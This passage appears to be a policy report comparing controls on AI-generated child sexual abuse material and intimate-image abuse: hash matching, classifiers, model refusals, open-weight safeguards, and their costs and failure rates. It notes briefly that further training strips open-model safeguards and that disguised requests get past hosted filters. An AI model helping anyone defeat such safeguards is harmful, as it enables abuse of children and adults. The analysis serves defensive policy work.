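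In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a joint safety protocol for developers and the services that host their models. Under the protocol, developers should make their models harder to prompt or adapt for CSAM. Hosts should monitor for misuse, control access to models and have a process for responding to problems they find. The protocol also lists unsolved technical problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model outputs.

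Thorn (2025) hopes that common technical standards will let outside auditors check companies' work. Thorn also argues, in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, that hosting sites can reduce the risk by removing models. It gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a well-intentioned model with CSAM in its training data, so a host following this advice might have to remove a popular base model as well as the add-ons made for abuse.

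AISI describes the protocol as a baseline and encourages companies to adopt it, but adoption is voluntary. Hosts that follow the protocol are expected to look for harmful models, whereas the exemption in the British offence requires them only to remove those they know about. Sites that profit from lax moderation have little reason to follow the protocol, though it may be useful to those that already moderate their uploads.

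## Cost and durability compared

Cost can deter companies from adopting voluntary safeguards. Hash matching has unusually detailed cost estimates because Ofcom had to consider whether recommending it was proportionate. Few companies have published what their other controls cost.

### What matching costs a platform

Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates that a system for matching uploads against lists of known CSAM costs £17,000 to £339,000 to build. The lower figure is based on an engineer spending about two months connecting the service to an outside supplier's software, with as much time again from other staff such as lawyers and product managers. The upper figure is based on 18 months at twice the median wage. Maintenance adds a quarter of the build cost each year.

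The platform also pays for software, hardware and access to fingerprint lists. Ofcom estimates this at £1,000 a year or more, rising with user numbers to a theoretical £1 million for a service that reaches everyone in the UK. The IWF charges its members from about £1,000 to more than £90,000 a year, depending on their size and industry, and the fee covers matching software as well as the list. Some start-ups may pay nothing, since the IWF's *How We Work With Companies* describes a free checking service for them that the IWF tested in July 2025.

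Ofcom estimated the cost of review using figures from companies that already match uploads. It calculated that a high-risk service with 700,000 monthly UK users would make about 311 reports a year and need 0.7 of a full-time moderator, costing £18,000 to £55,000 a year, or roughly £60 to £180 per report. With maintenance and technology included, the running cost is about £110 to £480 per report.

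The table gives Ofcom's estimates for three hypothetical services. The costs per user and the last two ten-year benefits are recalculated from its figures.

| | File-sharing service, 70,000 UK users | High-risk service, 700,000 UK users | Medium-risk service, 7 million UK users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per year | £8,000–£91,000 | £33,000–£150,000 | £118,000–£224,000 |
| Running cost per user per year | 11p–£1.30 | 5p–21p | 2p–3p |
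| Total cost over ten years | £73,000–£997,000 | £262,000–£1.43 million | £883,000–£1.97 million |
| Benefit per year | £72,000 | £314,000 | £692,000 |
| Benefit over ten years | £527,000 | £2.3 million | £5.1 million |

Ofcom's ten-year benefits for the two larger services are higher, at £2.8 million and £6.2 million. Those totals are nine times the annual benefit, so Ofcom apparently did not discount them by 3.5 per cent a year as it did the costs. After discounting, the benefits still exceed the costs in every case except a very small service with very high costs, a case Ofcom considers unlikely.

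Ofcom put a value only on preventing physical sexual abuse. It estimated that the service with 700,000 users would send 32 reports a year that police could act on, and that these would protect about three children. It valued each case at £107,731, using a Home Office estimate of the harm to a victim and the cost to public services. The estimated benefit therefore comes only from police acting on reports, and excludes the relief to a victim whose old pictures stop circulating.

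Some of the assumptions are rough. Ofcom assumed that matching on public content accounts for 40 per cent of the children British police protect, based on an expert's estimate of 30 to 50 per cent for matching generally. At 30 per cent, the annual benefit for the middle service would fall from £314,000 to about £236,000, which is still more than its highest running cost. Google objected that such general estimates couldn't be reliable, and Meta and other companies thought the estimates of labour or maintenance costs were too low.

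No comparable calculation exists for intimate images of adults. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* acknowledges "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" on the effects of matching them, and says Ofcom generally did not put a monetary value on the benefits. Connecting to a hash list may cost little. At Ofcom's wage rates, the 80 hours OnlyFans spent on the first phase of joining StopNCII would cost about £2,500 to £5,000.

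### Reviewers and victims

Looking at abuse images for a living can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, as Kale and colleagues note, and people who test models for abusive output face similar risks. Two companies told Ofcom that supporting their moderators' wellbeing costs money, but Ofcom's estimates don't include this. Reviewing every match protects innocent users but means that moderators see more abuse.

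Victims also do unpaid work searching for images of themselves. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes someone in contact with many affected women as saying they feel they must start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. Ofcom says a victim should have to report an image only once, after which matching finds the copies, but she still has to find the first one.

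The cost of reviewing a classifier's alarms depends heavily on where a company uses it. In the earlier example of 10 million uploads, reviewing the alarms took 84 hours. At Ofcom's rate of £20 to £39 an hour for a moderator, this costs about £1,700 to £3,300, or £18 to £34 for each harmful upload found. If the platform ran the same classifier only on the 10,000 files from reported accounts, review would cost less than 40 pence for each harmful file found.

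### What developers pay

Filtering the training data takes little computing power. For the language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, it took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. For images, the best child detector that used both picture and caption took 0.17 seconds per picture, so checking two billion pictures would take about 94,000 hours on one graphics card. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is just under $200,000, excluding the cost of staff and of checking the filter's mistakes.

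Testing has no published price. Black Forest Labs did not say what it paid a company to attack its FLUX.2 models. Judging one picture for each of the roughly 3,800 prompts, at 30 seconds per picture, would take about 32 hours per round, which suggests the judging itself is affordable. Legal advice, specialist testers and repeated rounds probably cost much more. Kale and colleagues report that some developers avoid testing for CSAM for legal reasons.

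The larger cost to a developer may be commercial. People made few altered versions of Stable Diffusion 2, and at least one user blamed the filter. Withholding a model's weights would also deprive other people of its legitimate uses. In support of open release, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the number from the year before. Nobody has put a value on the harmless projects that a restriction would prevent.

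### The controls side by side

The table combines these costs with the error rates and weaknesses described earlier. The figures come from different services and experiments, so they show rough scale and don't support a precise ranking.

| | Hash matching | Classifiers for uploads | Safeguards in a hosted model | Safeguards built into open weights | Removing models from sharing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
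| Who pays | Platform | Platform | Model's operator | Developer | Sharing site |
| Set-up cost | £17,000–£339,000 | No published figure | No published figure | Data filtering: under 1% of training compute for text; no published total for images | No published figure |
| Cost per item | About £110–£480 per report on a high-risk service | £18–£34 of review per harmful upload in the invented example | No published price; about 24% more computing for one 2025 filter | Nothing after release | No published figure |
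| Errors and who bears them | Innocent users accused; victims' pictures missed | The same, with innocent pictures that are harder to clear | Harmless requests refused; victims of requests that get through | Legitimate users get a weaker model; victims bear the failures | Makers of lawful models; people whose likeness stays available |
| What defeats it | Altered copies, new pictures and services that don't check | Unfamiliar material, missing context and encryption | Disguised requests, or a switch to an open model | Further training | Downloaded copies and other sites |
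| Repair after failure | Yes, for later uploads | Yes, by retraining | Yes, for all users at once | Only in new versions | Only for later downloads |
| Harms it reaches | Copies of known images on participating services | New images on services that can inspect them | Anything made on that service, even if never posted | Private use too, until someone alters the model | Casual access to abuse tools |

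The open-weights column differs most from the others in the repair row, because open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it.

The ability to repair a control helps only if the company uses it, as X's handling of Grok showed. With open weights, by contrast, the developer has to get a safeguard right before release but can't later neglect it or switch it off in other people's copies.

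### Harms that never reach a platform

Distribution controls work only if harmful content reaches a company that can inspect it. Someone who posts a fake nude to humiliate a classmate needs an audience, as does a group spreading terrorist propaganda. A platform therefore has a chance to act, although the damage may begin with the first view.

People can further train an open model on existing abuse images to make new pictures of the same victims, as Kale and colleagues describe, and keep the results on their own computers. A platform can't detect these files unless people back them up or share them.

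A blackmailer may send a picture to just one person. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 per cent of American victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41 per cent of such victims said someone had digitally manipulated the material. The second figure may include ordinary photo editing, so the two don't measure the same thing.

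Hash matching can weaken a blackmailer's threat if the victim has a copy of the picture to register with Take It Down or StopNCII, but the blackmailer can still send it directly to the victim's family.

Targeted fraud usually passes through an email provider, a phone network or a messaging service, but the text alone is often not enough to identify it. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on technology that detects a broader range of harms than its November rules cover. Banks can also delay suspicious payments, which works whether a person or a model wrote the message.

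Dangerous technical instructions may never leave the conversation with the model, because a person who asks how to make a weapon needs to read the answer and has no reason to post it. Filters on hosted models and removing dangerous knowledge from training data therefore matter much more here than controls on uploads. The remaining protection comes from outside AI, such as limits on who can buy the materials.

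### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people each want to make one abusive image and post it 10 times. A hosted model's refusals stop 900 of them, but 300 of those switch to an open model and succeed. Hash matching can't stop the first post of any image, but it blocks 80 per cent of later posts.

Refusals reduce the number of images people make from 1,000 to 400, with 100 made on the hosted model and 300 on an open one. Matching lets through the first of each image's ten posts and 20 per cent of the other nine, an average of 2.8 posts per image.

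| | Images made | Visible posts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refusals only | 400 | 4,000 |
| Matching only | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Both | 400 | 1,120 |

With these numbers, matching prevents more visible posts than refusals do, but it doesn't reduce the number of images made. If 100 of the 1,000 people wanted a picture only for blackmail, all 100 pictures would still be made with matching, compared with about 40 with refusals.

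The general formula is:

visible posts = N × [1 − r(1 − s)] × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − m)]

N is the number of intended images, r is the share that refusals stop, and s is the share of people refused who switch successfully. Each image is posted k times, and matching blocks a share m of the posts after the first. Only s varies in the next table.

| Share who switch | Images made | Visible posts with refusals only | Visible posts with both controls |
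|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 280 |
| 20% | 280 | 2,800 | 784 |
| One third | 400 | 4,000 | 1,120 |
| Two thirds | 700 | 7,000 | 1,960 |
| All | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,800 |

At a switching rate of 20 per cent, refusals alone leave as many visible posts as matching alone. Refusals do better than matching below that rate and worse above it. If everyone switches, refusals achieve nothing. No study cited here measures the true rate, and it surely differs between a teenager acting on impulse and an experienced offender.

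The comparison also depends on how many times people post each picture. If they post each one only once, matching blocks nothing, while refusals still reduce the number of posts from 1,000 to 400. At 100 posts per picture, matching alone leaves 20,800 of the 100,000 posts visible, and refusals alone leave 40,000.

Safeguards in open models can also reduce the number of people who switch successfully. If they stopped half of the 300 people who switched, people would make 250 images in total, and 700 posts would be visible with matching in place. But this works only if those people don't find an older or altered model instead.

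The example probably overstates how well a combination of controls works. The people who switch may be more determined than average, and each might make many images or post them on services that don't check uploads. If so, refusals would prevent fewer images than the simple calculation predicts, and matching would catch fewer of those that remain.

### The case for acting outside the model

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the malicious part may be a link the sender adds later. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be built outside the model, where companies such as email providers have more information.

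The argument against relying on model refusals is strong for fraud, because a model trained to refuse to write any email a fraudster could use would also refuse ordinary business correspondence. People can also easily remove refusals from open models.

The objection that a model lacks information about the user's purpose is much weaker for CSAM. As Kale and colleagues point out, AI-generated CSAM is itself illegal in most countries, so the purpose rarely matters. Intimate images of adults fall in between, because consent isn't visible in a photograph. A hosted service can avoid that problem by refusing to undress any real person, but it will then refuse some people who want to edit pictures of themselves.

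Safeguards outside the model also require a third party who can see the harm. An email provider can inspect a phishing message, but no third party can inspect a picture that never leaves the user's computer.

### How much risk an open model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should compare what people can do with an open model to what they could already do without it. Its method is to identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society can defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. The paper found the research of the time insufficient to judge the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyber attacks and biological weapons.

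For abuse images, the evidence of added risk is stronger. Kamachee and colleagues write that before 2022, making a convincing fake with ordinary editing software took considerable time and skill, and early AI generators were unreliable. Open image models and the software people built around them then made it possible to produce a sexual picture of a particular person in minutes from a few ordinary photographs. Kale and colleagues, citing Kapoor's group, call the added risk of AI-generated CSAM immediate and quantifiable.

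How much risk a new open image model adds depends a great deal on what it is compared with. It may add a serious risk compared with having no open image models, but very little compared with last month's best one. Suppose ten successive releases each made abuse 10 per cent easier by some measure. Each might look acceptable on its own, but together they would make abuse about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). An assessment of added risk should therefore also compare the new model with those available at a fixed earlier date.

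### When to restrict a capability

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) that limiting what AI systems can do, or who may use them, is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. Their main concern is that a restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse.

Email fraud meets the condition of serious harm but not the condition of targeting, since writing a convincing message is an everyday ability. Detailed knowledge of biological weapons is a better candidate because the harm could be enormous, platforms can do little about an answer given in private, and O'Brien and colleagues removed related knowledge from small models without lowering their scores on unrelated subjects.

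Sexual images of children also meet the conditions on harm and on the weakness of other measures, but it is difficult to find a targeted restriction for an open model. Filtering adult content out of the training data looks more promising than filtering out images of children. Restricting add-ons and apps made specifically for abuse is even better targeted, because it leaves the general model available.

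### Safety by design

Thorn and the IWF want developers to build protection into models before releasing them. Thorn's recommendations, which it wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, cover the development, deployment and maintenance of models, so they include many controls outside the model. People can support safety by design and still use hash matching.

The IWF calls for a British AI bill that would make testing before release compulsory. British law now provides for authorised bodies to test models for CSAM but, as the charity points out, doesn't require testing. The IWF also wants developers to use its list of more than 3 million fingerprints to keep known abuse images out of training data. In a survey of 2,204 British adults in March 2026, more than four in five supported regulation to make AI systems safe by design, though such a question doesn't measure what people would give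 up for it.

Cleaning the data this way costs little and is a sensible minimum, although it leaves the problem of combined concepts unsolved.

The charity wants a much more demanding standard, with tests to ensure that nobody can adapt a system to generate CSAM. Taken literally, that would probably rule out every capable open image model, since enough further training can undo any known safeguard. A workable law would have to state how much effort a model must withstand and who measures it. Without that threshold, regulators could end up banning open image models altogether or accepting tests of the unaltered model, from which they would learn little about what people can do with it after release.

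Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course for the most advanced models, in which a developer widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. This gradual approach suits a safeguard that nobody can repair later. But it needs common standards, because one company can publish the kind of model that another has withheld as too dangerous.

### Unsafe models already in circulation

Anyone can still use the early versions of Stable Diffusion, so abusers who face strong safeguards in a new model may return to an old one without them. The popularity of version 1 after the release of its filtered successor suggests that this happens.

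Unsafe models would make new safeguards pointless only if almost everyone who was refused by one model switched successfully to another. In the worked example, refusals still reduce the number of images by 60 per cent when a third of those refused switch, and by 30 per cent when two thirds do.

The misuse of Grok is evidence that many people don't switch tools. Open image models without effective safeguards had been available for more than three years when X users began using Grok to undress thousands of women in images. Some of those users may have done the same elsewhere before, but the sudden increase suggests that a convenient tool on a site people already visited led to a great deal of abuse that the older models had not.

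Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released four months earlier, in April 2022, supports the same view. OpenAI filtered the training data, kept the weights private, checked prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of individuals on a large scale. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images at that scale.

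The comparison can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of keeping the weights private. Outsiders can also find abuse made with an open model more easily, because people publish the altered versions. Still, both models were available in 2022, and the availability of one didn't lead people to use the other in the same way.

Older models also lack the abilities of newer ones. The image models of 2022 could not produce convincing video, and the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose sharply only in 2025, after capable open video models appeared. Better safeguards in those video models could have delayed some of that increase, even if people kept misusing older image generators. Once an unsafe video model is in circulation, safeguards in later models can delay only the misuse that depends on further improvements, such as longer or more realistic video.
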